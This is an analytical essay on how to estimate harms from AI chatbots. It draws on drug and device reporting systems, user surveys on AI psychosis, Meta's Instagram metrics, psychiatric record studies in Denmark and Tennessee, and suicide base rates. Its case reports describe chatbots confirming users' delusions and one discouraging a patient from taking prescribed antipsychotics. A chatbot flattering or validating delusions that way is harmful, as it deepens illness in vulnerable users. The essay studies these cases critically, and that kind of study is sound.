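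In August 2025, OpenAI said that it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. This is reasonable, since a visit from armed officers can be dangerous for someone in crisis. But a company with this policy can detect a suicide plan, show the user a crisis line, and never learn whether the user survived. If the user died, a law that requires companies to report the deaths they know about won't capture the case unless somebody tells the company.

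### What drug regulators learn from incomplete reports

Drug safety is a useful model for a reporting system because regulators have run one for decades and researchers have studied its failures. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. In the United States, doctors and patients can voluntarily report suspected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while manufacturers must report serious and unexpected ones within 15 days of learning of them. A valid report needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction, but it doesn't need proof that the drug caused the reaction.

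Since incomplete reports can't show how common a side effect is, regulators search them for unusual patterns. One standard tool is the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = (a / A) / (b / B)

Here A is the number of reports about one drug, and a is how many of those mention a particular reaction. B and b are the corresponding numbers for all other drugs. If 30 of 1,000 reports about a new drug mention liver failure, compared with 1,000 of 200,000 reports about all other drugs, the shares are 3% and 0.5%, so the ratio is 6. A common rule is to investigate when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and a statistical test suggests the excess is not due to chance.

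If doctors report only a twentieth of the new drug's side effects, both a and A shrink by the same factor and the ratio stays at 6, so a regulator can learn something from very incomplete data. The method fails when doctors are more likely to report some reactions than others. For example, a newspaper story about liver failure could lead them to report more cases of it, and the ratio would rise even if the drug were harmless.

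The best-known estimate of how many drug side effects never reach official reporting schemes comes from *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies from 12 countries. Most such studies find side effects by a more thorough method, such as searching hospital records, and then check how many were reported to the scheme. The median share unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. In studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%.

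Small differences between these percentages imply large differences in the true number of cases. If 82% of cases go unreported, the true number is about 5.6 times the reported one. At 94% it is about 17 times, and at 98% it is 50 times. So even in a field where researchers have measured under-reporting dozens of times, the correction could be off by a factor of nine.

Nobody has measured under-reporting for chatbots, and the drug figure is not a substitute. We might expect more chatbot cases to be missed, because a coroner may not know that a dead man used a chatbot, whereas a doctor who sees a rash knows what the patient has been taking. But we might also expect fewer to be missed, because reporters are looking for chatbot suicides, while most drug side effects are not newsworthy. Multiplying the documented suicides by 17 would therefore give a number that looks precise but isn't supported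 by evidence.

The reasons for the gap may apply to chatbots more readily than its size does. In a 2009 review of 45 studies, Elena Lopez-Gonzalez and colleagues found that health professionals often failed to report drug reactions because they thought only severe ones mattered, were too busy, or feared looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion. A psychiatrist whose manic patient has spent three weeks talking to a chatbot might well hesitate for the same reasons, and also has no established place to send a report.

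Reports of harm from a drug are least useful when the suspected harm is also a symptom of the illness it treats. Depressed people sometimes become suicidal with or without antidepressants, so a report that a patient on these drugs became suicidal is weak evidence that the drug was the cause. The FDA based its 2004 warning about antidepressants for children and teenagers on pooled data from 24 placebo-controlled trials. About 4% of the young people taking an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, against 2% of those taking a placebo. None of them died by suicide, so a count of deaths would have missed that the drugs appeared to double the risk of this serious warning sign. Reports about chatbots have the same problem, since people may turn to a chatbot because they are already in despair.

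Companies don't always file compulsory reports on time. US makers of medical devices generally have 30 days to tell the FDA about a death, a serious injury or a dangerous malfunction. In a 2025 BMJ study, Alexander Everhart and colleagues examined more than four million such reports from 2019 to 2022. About 71% arrived on time, and about 9% came more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. Many others had missing or invalid dates, so the researchers couldn't tell whether they were late.

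Regulators may also receive reports that the public can't see. In 2019, Kaiser Health News revealed that device makers had filed at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016 through a programme that kept them out of the FDA's public database. A surgeon who searched that database for problems with a device could have thought the device was safer than it was. People could make the same mistake about chatbots if some reports are confidential and they treat a short public list as the whole record.

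### Why automated cars are easier to count

The data on automated cars is much better. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and it publishes the data. Under the rules as amended in 2025, companies have five days to report the more serious crashes. To decide whether a crash counts, a company has to check whether the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, but doesn't have to judge whether the system was at fault.

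The companies also know how far their cars have driven. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had logged 56.7 million miles without a human driver by January 2025. Its researchers calculated the number of crashes per mile and compared it with the rate for human drivers in the same cities. They had to adjust the human figures because people don't report every crash to the police. The US regulator estimates that about a third of crashes with non-fatal injuries go unreported.

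The 30-second rule could partly carry over to chatbots. A company could report a death if the user had been active in the previous 30 days, which it can look up. But a crash happens at a definite time and place, and few people are in a driverless car when it happens. If a chatbot has more than a billion users, tens of thousands of people who die by suicide each year will have used it recently, even if it contributed to none of their deaths. A workable rule would need another condition, such as a risk signal in the conversations. The company's software would have to recognise that signal, and tests of ChatGPT's alerts to parents suggest that dangerous conversations can pass without any visible response.

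Chatbots also have no good equivalent of miles driven, because every mile carries some risk of a crash, whereas most messages carry no risk of suicide. The closest equivalent would be the number of people who showed signs of danger in a given month and how long they had been showing them.

Harm from a chatbot can also develop much more slowly than a crash. A crash report can describe the last few seconds in detail, because the cause usually lies there. If a man withdrew from his friends over five months of nightly conversations with a chatbot, a form that asked only about his last chat might show no sign of harm. The report would have to cover the whole period: how often he used the chatbot, when the warning signs began, and whether its replies changed.

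### The case against mandatory reports, and how to answer it

Privacy is the most serious objection to compulsory reporting. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and some might stop if they thought a government office could read the conversation. Compulsory reporting could itself do harm if it drove people like Sophie Rottenberg away from the one place where they talked about suicide, although they might turn to a person instead.

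Much of this concern is about transcripts, which a report doesn't need to include. It could give the person's age group, the model, the length of use, the number of days with risk signals, and whether the chatbot offered help. SB 243 already bans identifying information from its yearly reports. Rare combinations of details can still identify someone in a small town, so a regulator would have to publish totals and keep individual reports confidential. The company could preserve the full conversations and release them only to a court, or to researchers with the family's consent.

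No agency could read a report on each of the roughly 1.2 million ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. Reports of deaths and hospital admissions would be far fewer. The risk signals could go into a monthly total, which researchers need as a denominator.

False attribution is harder to deal with. Once a regulator has a list of "chatbot deaths", newspapers will print the total as if chatbots had caused them all. Drug regulators warn that a report in their data doesn't prove causation, but people regularly ignore the warning. It would help to record separately whether the chatbot was merely present or appears to have contributed, and to have an independent panel judge this instead of the company or the family, although the panel would often have to answer "unknown".

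Companies also object to the cost. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an early version of Adam's Law unless legislators amended it, though CalChamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) called it "an important step in the right direction." According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the coalition found the bill's duties too prescriptive and burdensome, and a startup group warned of disproportionate costs for small companies. These complaints were about the whole bill, and a short form for each known death would cost little compared with age checks and yearly audits. A law could also exempt companies with few users from reporting monthly totals.

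These duties also start only when a company knows about a death, which gives companies a reason not to find out. A company that follows up on users in crisis will have deaths to report, unlike one that never asks.

The remedy is to let relatives, doctors and coroners report a suspected case directly to a public body, which would then require the company to say whether the person had an account and what its systems had detected. New York's frontier law already lets the public submit reports, though only about disasters, and California's June draft would have done something similar for children. Coroners could make the biggest difference by routinely asking about chatbot use after a suicide, as they ask about medication. Finding a case would then no longer depend on a friend happening to look at the person's laptop.

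Researchers could use such a system to start estimating the detection probability for deaths, by checking how many of the coroners' cases the companies had reported independently. Survivors would be harder to count because coroners don't investigate their cases.

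## Surveys of users and the people around them

Surveys can uncover cases that never led to a lawsuit or a news story, because survivors or their friends can report them. They also count people instead of messages, so many routine messages don't make harm look rarer. But the results depend on what people remember, what they are willing to admit, and what they think the chatbot did.

### Alexander's count of AI psychosis

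Scott Alexander estimated how common AI psychosis is from a 2025 survey of readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He didn't tell them the subject in advance, so people with a story to tell had no special reason to take part. The main question was whether they, their family, their co-workers or any of their 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. Of 4,156 respondents, 1.7% said yes. A few knew of more than one case, which brought the total to 77.

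Alexander assumed that each respondent had 50 relatives and co-workers on average, or 150 close people including the friends. The sum is then:

4,156 × 150 = 623,400 people

77 / 623,400 = about 1 in 8,100

He treated this as a yearly rate because chatbots had been popular for only about a year, and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

The figure of 150 is a guess, which he tested by also asking how many close people had an identical twin or were called Michael. If respondents had been thinking of only 75 people each, both rates would have come out at about half their known values. The survey gave 0.3% for twins, against a true rate of 0.4%, and 1.2% for Michaels, against 1.3% in the United States, so 150 is probably about right.

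People know their friends' names, but a friend may hide a delusion about a chatbot, so the test doesn't show that respondents know about their friends' psychosis. Alexander accepts this and describes his figure as an estimate of cases severe enough for friends to notice. His denominator also includes people who never use chatbots, which makes the rate among users look lower than it is. Other problems push the estimate up. Of the 66 cases that respondents described clearly enough to classify, 6 didn't seem psychotic, and another 16 involved people who had picked up odd ideas but were otherwise mostly normal. ChatGPT had also been available for well over two years, so some cases may have been older than he assumed.

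| Change to the calculation | Resulting rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 8,100 |
| Friends notice only half the cases | 1 in 4,000 |
| Only half of the close people use chatbots | 1 in 4,000 users |
| The cases happened over two years | 1 in 16,000 a year |
| The 22 doubtful cases are typical of all 77 and don't count | 1 in 12,000 |

The rate is 1 in 2,000 with both changes that raise it and 1 in 24,000 with both changes that lower it. Alexander offered only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and by that standard it holds up reasonably well.

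Alexander also considers whether respondents' social circles overlap, so that two readers report the same friend. This matters less than it seems, because the friend is also counted twice among the 623,400. Isolation is a bigger problem. He theorizes that a chatbot is most dangerous when it makes up most of a person's social life and nobody else is around to challenge a strange idea. But someone that isolated is on few people's lists of 100 closest friends, so the survey will tend to miss the people most at risk.

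Alexander's readers are richer, better educated and more enthusiastic about AI than the public. He thinks the effects of these differences roughly cancel out, and he expects the readers' friends and relatives to be more typical of the public than the readers themselves. The rate did not differ between Americans and non-Americans. The sample could still be biased, but only a large bias would change the rate's order of magnitude.

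### Who the cases were

Alexander sorted the 60 remaining cases by what respondents said about the person's history:

| History and outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Already had a diagnosis such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder | 19 |
| Had a major risk factor, such as drug use, PTSD or an obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 |
| No known risk factor, and became eccentric but not clearly psychotic | 16 |
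| No known risk factor, and became fully psychotic | 6 |

The last row has six of the 60 cases, so Alexander put the strict rate at a tenth of the loose one, or 1 in 100,000 a year. With so few cases, the real rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 240,000 to 1 in 41,000, allowing only for chance. Some of the six may also belong in a different row, because respondents weren't asked for a full medical history and a friend may not know about an earlier breakdown.

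The strict rate helps in judging whether chatbots can make healthy people psychotic, but it is too narrow a measure of safety because it leaves out other serious harms. For example, it would exclude a man with well-controlled bipolar disorder who stops sleeping and relapses after a chatbot tells him for a week that he is a genius. However, people with bipolar disorder also relapse without chatbots, and the survey can't show how many of the 38 people in the first two rows would have become ill anyway.

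Even so, the survey suggests that public sources miss nearly all such cases. The strict rate alone implies thousands of cases a year among ChatGPT's users, of which lawsuits and news stories describe a small fraction. Readers of one blog knew of 77 possible cases, more than twice the number of suits in the San Francisco proceeding, although a lawsuit requires much more evidence than a survey answer.

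### A later survey with much higher figures

The Collective Intelligence Project's *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities* reports a similar survey with a more varied sample of about 2,000 people around the world. Of these, 13.7% said they had seen AI distort a close friend's or partner's sense of reality. Nearly 60% said they knew someone, including acquaintances and online contacts, who had shared or shown signs of a deeply concerning experience with a chatbot.

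The 13.7% is eight times Alexander's 1.7%, even though each respondent was reporting on far fewer people. If each respondent had ten close friends and partners, about 1.5% of those people would have been affected, more than a hundred times the rate in Alexander's survey.

The difference in wording probably explains much of the gap. "Reality-distorting effects" could describe a friend who thinks the CIA speaks to him through ChatGPT, or one who has become too confident in a bad business plan. Alexander's respondents read a psychiatrist's blog, so they may also have applied a stricter idea of psychosis. The later survey is therefore poor evidence that Alexander's figure is a hundred times too low, but its method also differs too much from his to confirm the figure.

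Survey respondents who scored higher on a questionnaire about delusional ideas were more likely to hide from family and therapists how much they used AI (a moderate correlation of 0.42). This bears on one of his assumptions, because friends may miss many cases if the people most prone to delusions are also the most secretive.

### Young adults at risk of psychosis

Buck and Maheux's *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (2026) asked people about themselves. In July 2025 they recruited Americans aged 18 to 25 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. After they removed incomplete and careless responses, 952 people remained, of whom 846 had used generative AI.

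Everyone filled in a 21-item questionnaire about experiences that can precede psychosis, such as unusual suspicions, and how distressing these were. Among the AI users, 241 scored high enough to count as being at elevated risk. A clinician examining them would be more likely to find a real risk of psychosis, but a high score does not mean they were ill.

| | Elevated risk | Low risk | Odds ratio |
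|---|---|---|---|
| Uses chatbots several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% | 2.56 |
| Sees AI as a companion | 46.9% | 33.4% | 1.76 |
| Sees AI as a friend | 50.6% | 28.9% | 2.52 |
| Sees AI as a romantic partner | 6.6% | 2.6% | 2.62 |
| Sees AI as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% | 3.08 |
| AI reveals that they are special or powerful | 28.2% | 8.8% | 4.09 |
| AI gives them facts about how others are working to harm them | 17.0% | 3.1% | 6.32 |

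An odds ratio compares two groups by how many people in each say yes for every one who says no. In the elevated group, 112 people saw AI as a therapist and 129 didn't, which gives odds of 0.87. In the low-risk group, 133 did and 472 didn't, which gives odds of 0.28. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.08. This doesn't mean that people in the elevated group were three times as likely to see AI as a therapist, because the share who did was only about twice as high as in the low-risk group.

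The last two rows come from a list of 16 statements about delusion-like experiences with AI. Agreement in the elevated group ranged from 13.3% to 30.7%, and was highest for the statement that AI systems are at their core an attempt by powerful people to control the world. One in seven low-risk people also agreed with that statement, which can be a political opinion as easily as a delusion. The statements about personal messages and persecution are more worrying, and roughly a quarter of the elevated group agreed with several of them.

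The study is cross-sectional, meaning that it questioned everyone once, so it can't show whether chatbot use or suspicion came first. A chatbot may have fed people's suspicions, or suspicious people may have gone to a chatbot because their friends had stopped listening. Loneliness could also have led to both. In addition, both questionnaires cover unusual beliefs, so someone who thinks strangers are plotting against him will tend to score high on both, even if the chatbot has made no difference. Buck and Maheux acknowledge the overlap and say that their data show neither harm nor benefit.

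The study helps estimate how common risky conversations are, which is the denominator for any rate of harm. People at elevated risk were no more likely than others to have tried AI, but they used it more often and discussed their odd ideas with it. Such conversations may therefore be much more common than OpenAI's figure of 0.07% of weekly users with possible psychosis or mania suggests, because a detector built for emergencies won't flag milder ideas.

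### Users who felt helped and users who felt uneasy

Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* describes a nationally representative survey of 507 American adults for George Mason University in December 2025. In it, 53.6% said they used chatbots to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs, and about 15% said they did so every day.

The survey counts people rather than messages, so its figure can be higher than the 11% of ChatGPT messages found to express views or feelings. Someone who asks for 50 recipes and gets help with one panic attack counts fully in the survey, but the panic attack is only one of their 51 messages in the company's data. The survey figure may still be a little high, since Mills Rodrigo cites another survey in which 52% of Americans used chatbots weekly for any purpose. Both figures could be right if many people turn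 to a chatbot for stress only occasionally, or if "manage stress" included practical help, such as with an overdue tax return.

Ryan McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 in early 2025 for *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (2025). About 13% had used AI for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and nearly 93% of those found the advice at least somewhat helpful. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 teenagers that spring for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025). Of those who had used an AI companion, 34% had felt uncomfortable with something it had said or done.

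The 93% figure doesn't prove that chatbots are good for teenagers, nor does the 34% figure prove that they are dangerous. A teenager can find advice helpful because it agreed with them, or feel uncomfortable because a character made a clumsy joke. In Anthropic's data, users gave more approval than average to conversations that appeared to leave them with a false belief. The Collective Intelligence Project's respondents often named "validation and understanding" as a main benefit, and 44.5% said that AI made them more certain of important beliefs, which could be a benefit or the start of a problem, depending on the belief.

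For *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty of them, or 3%, said without being asked that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. A direct question might have produced more such reports. These are probably the 30 users whom Techdirt mentions.

If Alexander's 77 cases are taken seriously, these 30 should be too, and the same tests apply to both. Neither group of respondents could know what would have happened without a chatbot. The friends of Alexander's respondents might have become psychotic anyway, and the students might never have attempted suicide, or might have phoned someone instead. Most people who consider suicide don't die by it, so the 30 reports can't be treated as a count of lives saved, nor the 77 reports of AI psychosis as a count of people whom a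 chatbot made ill.

The Replika survey is also biased towards good outcomes. It covered people who had used the app for at least a month, so it left out those who had quit after a bad experience. It also couldn't include anyone who had died. Alexander's method can include deaths because it asks people about their friends, and it could measure benefits too. A survey could ask people how many of their 100 closest friends a chatbot had talked out of suicide, and how many had become suicidal while confiding in one. Friends would miss many cases of both kinds, but the two counts would have the same weaknesses.

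### Two measures of Instagram

Instagram's parent company, Meta, has measured bad experiences in two ways, with very different results. Its public measure, which it calls its most important metric, is prevalence, the share of content views that go to material breaking its rules. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Instagram at 0.14% to 0.15% in the second quarter of 2026.

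The other measure is an internal Meta survey from the summer of 2021, described in slides that became public as a court exhibit (Meta, 2024). Users in a random sample each answered questions about five issues from a list of 22, saying whether each issue had happened to them in the last seven days, earlier, or never. *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude Images* (Rozen, 2026) reports that among those aged 13 to 15, about 8% had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to, and 19% had seen unwanted nudity.

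Both measures can be right, because people look at so many posts that a small share of views can reach a large share of people. In the third quarter of 2021, Meta reported that bullying and harassment made up 0.05% to 0.06% of views on Instagram. In the survey, 31.1% of users aged 22 to 26 had seen someone being bullied in the past week. If bullying were spread evenly, a person would need to see only about 680 posts a week, or just under 100 a day, to have a 31% chance of coming across it.

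Prevalence also counts only what breaks the rules. A message from a stranger asking a 14-year-old for a photo can be frightening without violating any policy. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who later advised Instagram, wanted the company to measure what share of bad experiences came from rule-breaking material, according to internal documents published by the Social Media Victims Law Center (2023). In the survey, 68.6% of people who had recently received unwanted sexual advances said they received them in private messages, which a measure based on views of posts would presumably miss.

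Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said in a deposition that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic", and some of this survey's numbers do need to be read carefully. According to the slides, 51.6% of respondents had at least one issue in the past week, but the 22 issues included seeing too many ads and the app crashing. Age was the last question, and only 67.5% of people got that far, so the figures for teenagers leave out everyone who gave up early. Still, such flaws probably don't explain how a problem affecting only a handful of teenagers could appear to affect 8% of them. Béjar disagreed with Mosseri, writing that the person who experiences harassment is "the source of truth" about it. That is reasonable for harassment, but self-reports are less reliable for delusions because a person who has one usually doesn't know it.

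Mosseri also said that Meta doesn't generally share its survey results, so for two years the public had only the smaller numbers. Béjar gave the documents to the US Senate in 2023. Testifying in August 2026 in a case brought by US states, he said that young users had harmful experiences far more often than Meta publicly acknowledged, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026). Meta settled with 47 states that month, which ended the trial before a verdict, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

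The figures AI companies publish resemble prevalence figures more than Meta's survey, because they mostly measure traffic and whether replies follow the company's own guide. A reply can follow the guide and still leave someone worse off, for instance by being so pleasant that the person stops calling their sister.

Meta sent its survey both to ordinary users and to a holdout group, who had not received recent changes from some of Instagram's safety and well-being teams. Ordinary users were less likely than the holdout group to report disturbing violent images, but more likely to worry about their data. Whenever AI companies release a new model to some users before others, they could run a similar comparison to test whether their safety work changes what happens to people.

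A survey would need a very large sample to detect a change in the rate of serious harm. If 1 user in 10,000 had a psychotic episode in a year with the old model and 1 in 20,000 with the new one, the survey would need nearly half a million people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Asking respondents about their friends wouldn't solve this problem, because the friends might be using either model. A survey of a few thousand people could detect changes only in more common problems that may come before an episode, such as sleepless nights or the belief that a chatbot is sending personal messages.

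## Medical records and background rates

Unlike surveys, hospital records cover hundreds of thousands of patients and include psychotic episodes and suicide attempts recorded as they happen. Researchers in Denmark and the United States have searched such records for signs that a chatbot contributed.

### The Aarhus study

In 2023, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University, warned that chatbots might produce delusions in people prone to psychosis. His team later searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025 by the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region, which cover about 1.4 million people. Petrova (2026) describes the method in *AI and mental health*. The researchers searched more than ten million clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings generated by ChatGPT. Two of them independently read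 every matching note, judged whether chatbot use might have worsened the patient's condition, and discussed any disagreements.

| Finding | Patients |
|---|---|
| Notes mention a chatbot | 126 |
| Possible harm | 38 |
| – mainly delusions | 11 |
| – mainly suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 6 |
| – mainly an eating disorder | 5 |
| Apparently constructive use, such as companionship or learning about symptoms | 32 |
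| Help with practical tasks | 20 |

The other 16 cases of possible harm included mania, compulsions and anxiety. Many of the 38 would not count as serious harm in the sense used here. The 38 include a patient who used a chatbot to count calories obsessively, whether or not the habit led to a hospital admission.

Dividing 38 by 54,000 gives 0.07%, or about 1 patient in 1,400. This figure doesn't measure how many psychiatric patients chatbots harm, because nobody systematically asked the 54,000 whether they used one. A chatbot appears in the notes only if someone mentioned it and a clinician thought it worth recording, so the records can't distinguish a patient who used ChatGPT every night without mentioning it from one who never used it. The search could also miss patients whose notes named only another product, such as Replika.

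The number of unrecorded users is probably large. According to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, surveys in Germany, Britain and the United States suggest that roughly 25% to 50% of respondents use chatbots for their mental health. Some of those surveys covered only people who already used chatbots, and Danish patients may have started using them later. Even if only a tenth of the 54,000 patients had used chatbots this way, that would be 5,400 people, 43 times as many as the notes mention.

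The comparison of 38 harmful cases with 32 constructive ones is no more reliable. A psychiatrist will record that a patient believes ChatGPT is sending coded messages, because it affects the diagnosis, but may not record that a lonely patient enjoys chatting to it. But patients may also hide the conversations that worry their families most. We don't know which kind of omission is more common.

In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg". He attributes part of the rise in such notes to staff becoming more aware of the technology, and the researchers say the study does not show a direct causal link. Some patients would have become just as ill without a chatbot. Østergaard still thinks the evidence is good enough to advise caution for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That seems sensible, since a doctor can advise caution on much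 weaker evidence than a rate estimate requires.

Hospital staff can miss a case even when the patient mentions the chatbot. In 2025 a Danish man in his twenties arrived at a psychiatric emergency department with mania and grandiose delusions. He said that some of his ideas had come up while he was writing to ChatGPT, but the staff did not pursue it. About six months after leaving hospital, he read a newspaper article about chatbot delusions by a journalist who had looked for Danish cases and found none. His psychiatrist read the conversations only after he contacted the journalist, and reading them also led to a firmer diagnosis.

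### A larger search in Tennessee

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. The search covered 215,712 mental health patients and notes from December 2022 to April 2026. The researchers found 73 patients who had a diagnosed psychotic disorder and whose notes mentioned AI in a relevant way. Chatbot use appeared to have worsened the psychosis in 28 of them. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used chatbots for neutral purposes such as finding recipes.

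The 28 cases are 0.013% of the patients, or about 1 in 7,700. The Danish rate for delusions alone is broadly similar, at 11 in 54,000, or about 1 in 4,900. But neither hospital system routinely asked about chatbots, so the rates may be similar only because clinicians in both places rarely wrote about chatbots.

The denominator also makes the Vanderbilt rate look low. Only patients with a psychotic disorder could count as cases, but the 0.013% is a share of everyone who received mental health care. If 5% of those patients had a psychotic disorder (an invented figure), the rate among them would be about 1 in 385. Bergson and colleagues write that their estimate "converges" with OpenAI's figures of 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. The similarity is a coincidence at best, because a share of patients over more than three years can't confirm a share of users in one week or a share of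 messages.

Of the 28 patients who seemed to have got worse because of chatbot use, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 neutral users and 8 of the 28 patients with delusions about AI. The researchers suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. Another possible explanation is that doctors take a fuller history when they meet a new patient, and so are more likely to hear about the chatbot.

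People having a first psychotic episode may already have had another mental illness. Of the 28 patients, 25 had taken psychiatric medication before and 16 had previously been in a psychiatric hospital. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases. In only three did it seem to have set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person. The researchers based these judgements on clinical notes, not chat logs, and used a rating system that nobody has clinically validated.

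Twenty-four of the 28 cases date from after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Those months made up 57% of the study period, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases in them. The excess fits the common view that GPT-4o was too agreeable, but it also fits growth in the number of users and in doctors' awareness. The study can't separate these explanations.

### What single cases can show about cause

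Case reports cover very few people but contain much more detail, sometimes including the conversations. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, has a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. The showers are a symptom of the mania, not a cause. Sarma says in an article by UCSF (2026) that heavy chatbot use could be the same kind of symptom. It could also bring on psychosis in someone who would otherwise never have had it, or make an illness that was coming anyway start sooner or become more severe. In the first case the chatbot is only present, in the second it causes the harm, and in the third it contributes to it.

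*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania, whom Sarma and other psychiatrists treated. After 36 hours without sleep while on call, she started asking GPT-4o whether her dead brother had left behind an AI version of himself. ChatGPT told her that it could not replace him, but also that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she was not crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital. Her delusions went away with treatment.

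Three months later she became ill again. By then ChatGPT had moved her to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and her delusions returned largely without its encouragement. In both episodes she was short of sleep, taking a prescribed stimulant and using a chatbot intensively, and before the second she had also stopped taking her antipsychotic medication. Pierre and colleagues accept that the second episode supports a more coincidental role for chatbots, but they conclude from the logs before the first that ChatGPT helped her delusions to form. ChatGPT probably contributed to the first episode. The second suggests that a model with better replies will not always prevent the illness.

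Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. He became manic after taking several drugs at a party and had slept about five hours in six nights. ChatGPT praised his "spiritual awakening" and played down the possibility of mania. Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. The evidence that ChatGPT affected his treatment is stronger. It discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed, and he cited advice from a chatbot when he refused it. But many manic patients refuse medication, and he might have done so without that advice.

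*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of chatbot messages after they took away her phone. The chatbot's replies had suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a fever, total insomnia and fluctuating confusion, any of which could point to a physical illness, and her doctors ordered extensive tests.

The Danish man who contacted the journalist offers the strongest case that ChatGPT caused a mental illness. Neither he nor his family had a history of mental illness, he took no drugs, and his smartwatch showed that he generally slept about eight hours a night. He was under stress from his thesis and serious illness in the family. Over several weeks, ChatGPT confirmed his belief that he belonged to a secret movement that could predict the stock market. He and his psychiatrist both think he would not have become ill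 without ChatGPT. They may be right, but a first manic episode often comes in a person's twenties and can occur without a family history.

Case reports can therefore show that a chatbot reinforced a delusion, and sometimes when, but not how often this happens. They are also easy to overcount. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a 2026 review, lists an expert commentary as Case 21 and another review as Case 22 in its table of cases.

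Reporters have gathered accounts from more clinicians than medical journals have published. *Psychiatrists Increasingly Navigating How To Treat Problems Caused By AI Chatbots* says that The New York Times heard from more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, and over 30 described emergencies such as psychosis or suicidal thoughts. Many also saw benefits, such as patients who understood their diagnoses better. The accounts make it hard to dismiss the problem as a few odd lawsuits, but they can't be used to estimate a rate, since clinicians who had seen a dramatic case were presumably more willing to talk.

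### How many users would die by suicide anyway

For suicide, we can estimate how many deaths to expect among users if chatbots have no effect at all. About 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, according to WHO's *Suicide worldwide in 2021*, the latest global estimate from the World Health Organization. The International Association for Suicide Prevention gives the rate in IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) as 8.9 per 100,000 people, after adjusting for differences in age between countries. Rounding up to 9 and using the 800 million weekly users that ChatGPT had in October 2025:

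800,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 72,000 suicides a year

That is nearly 1,400 a week. Sam Altman reached a similar figure, 1,500, in a 2025 interview with Tucker Carlson. He started from 15,000 suicides a week worldwide and supposed that 10% of those people had used ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). "We probably didn't save their lives," he said. With the 1.2 billion users that Altman claimed in September 2026, the yearly figure would be about 108,000, or lower if OpenAI counts some people twice.

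Users are not a random sample of the world, so 72,000 could be too high or too low. Small children hardly ever die by suicide and rarely have accounts, so leaving them out raises the expected rate. Elderly people are also underrepresented, which probably lowers the rate, because suicide is common among them in many countries compared with other age groups. Users' wealth, education and mental health may also differ from the average.

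Suicide rates also vary by country. The US rate was 14.2 per 100,000 in 2022, according to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, while Global Issues' *‘Shift the narrative’ on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually* (2025) gives 10.1 for Europe and 4.0 for the Eastern Mediterranean. If 18% of users are American and the rest have the world rate, the total rises to about 79,000. The world rate is uncertain, since WHO considers death registration good enough to use directly in only 86 of 183 countries, but the true total is still very likely in the tens of thousands.

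### Why a chat log alone does not show cause

Many people will therefore use ChatGPT and then die by suicide without any connection between the two. Some of them will also have talked to it about suicide. If only 1% of the 72,000 had done so, there would be 720 such chat logs a year, even if the replies never made any difference. The public count for 2025, across all chatbots, is ten suicides.

On these assumptions, more than 98% of such logs never become public. We can infer little from this about deaths to which a chatbot contributed, because logs with shocking replies are much more likely to become public. But the public count is unlikely to be nearly complete unless almost nobody who dies by suicide has confided in a chatbot.

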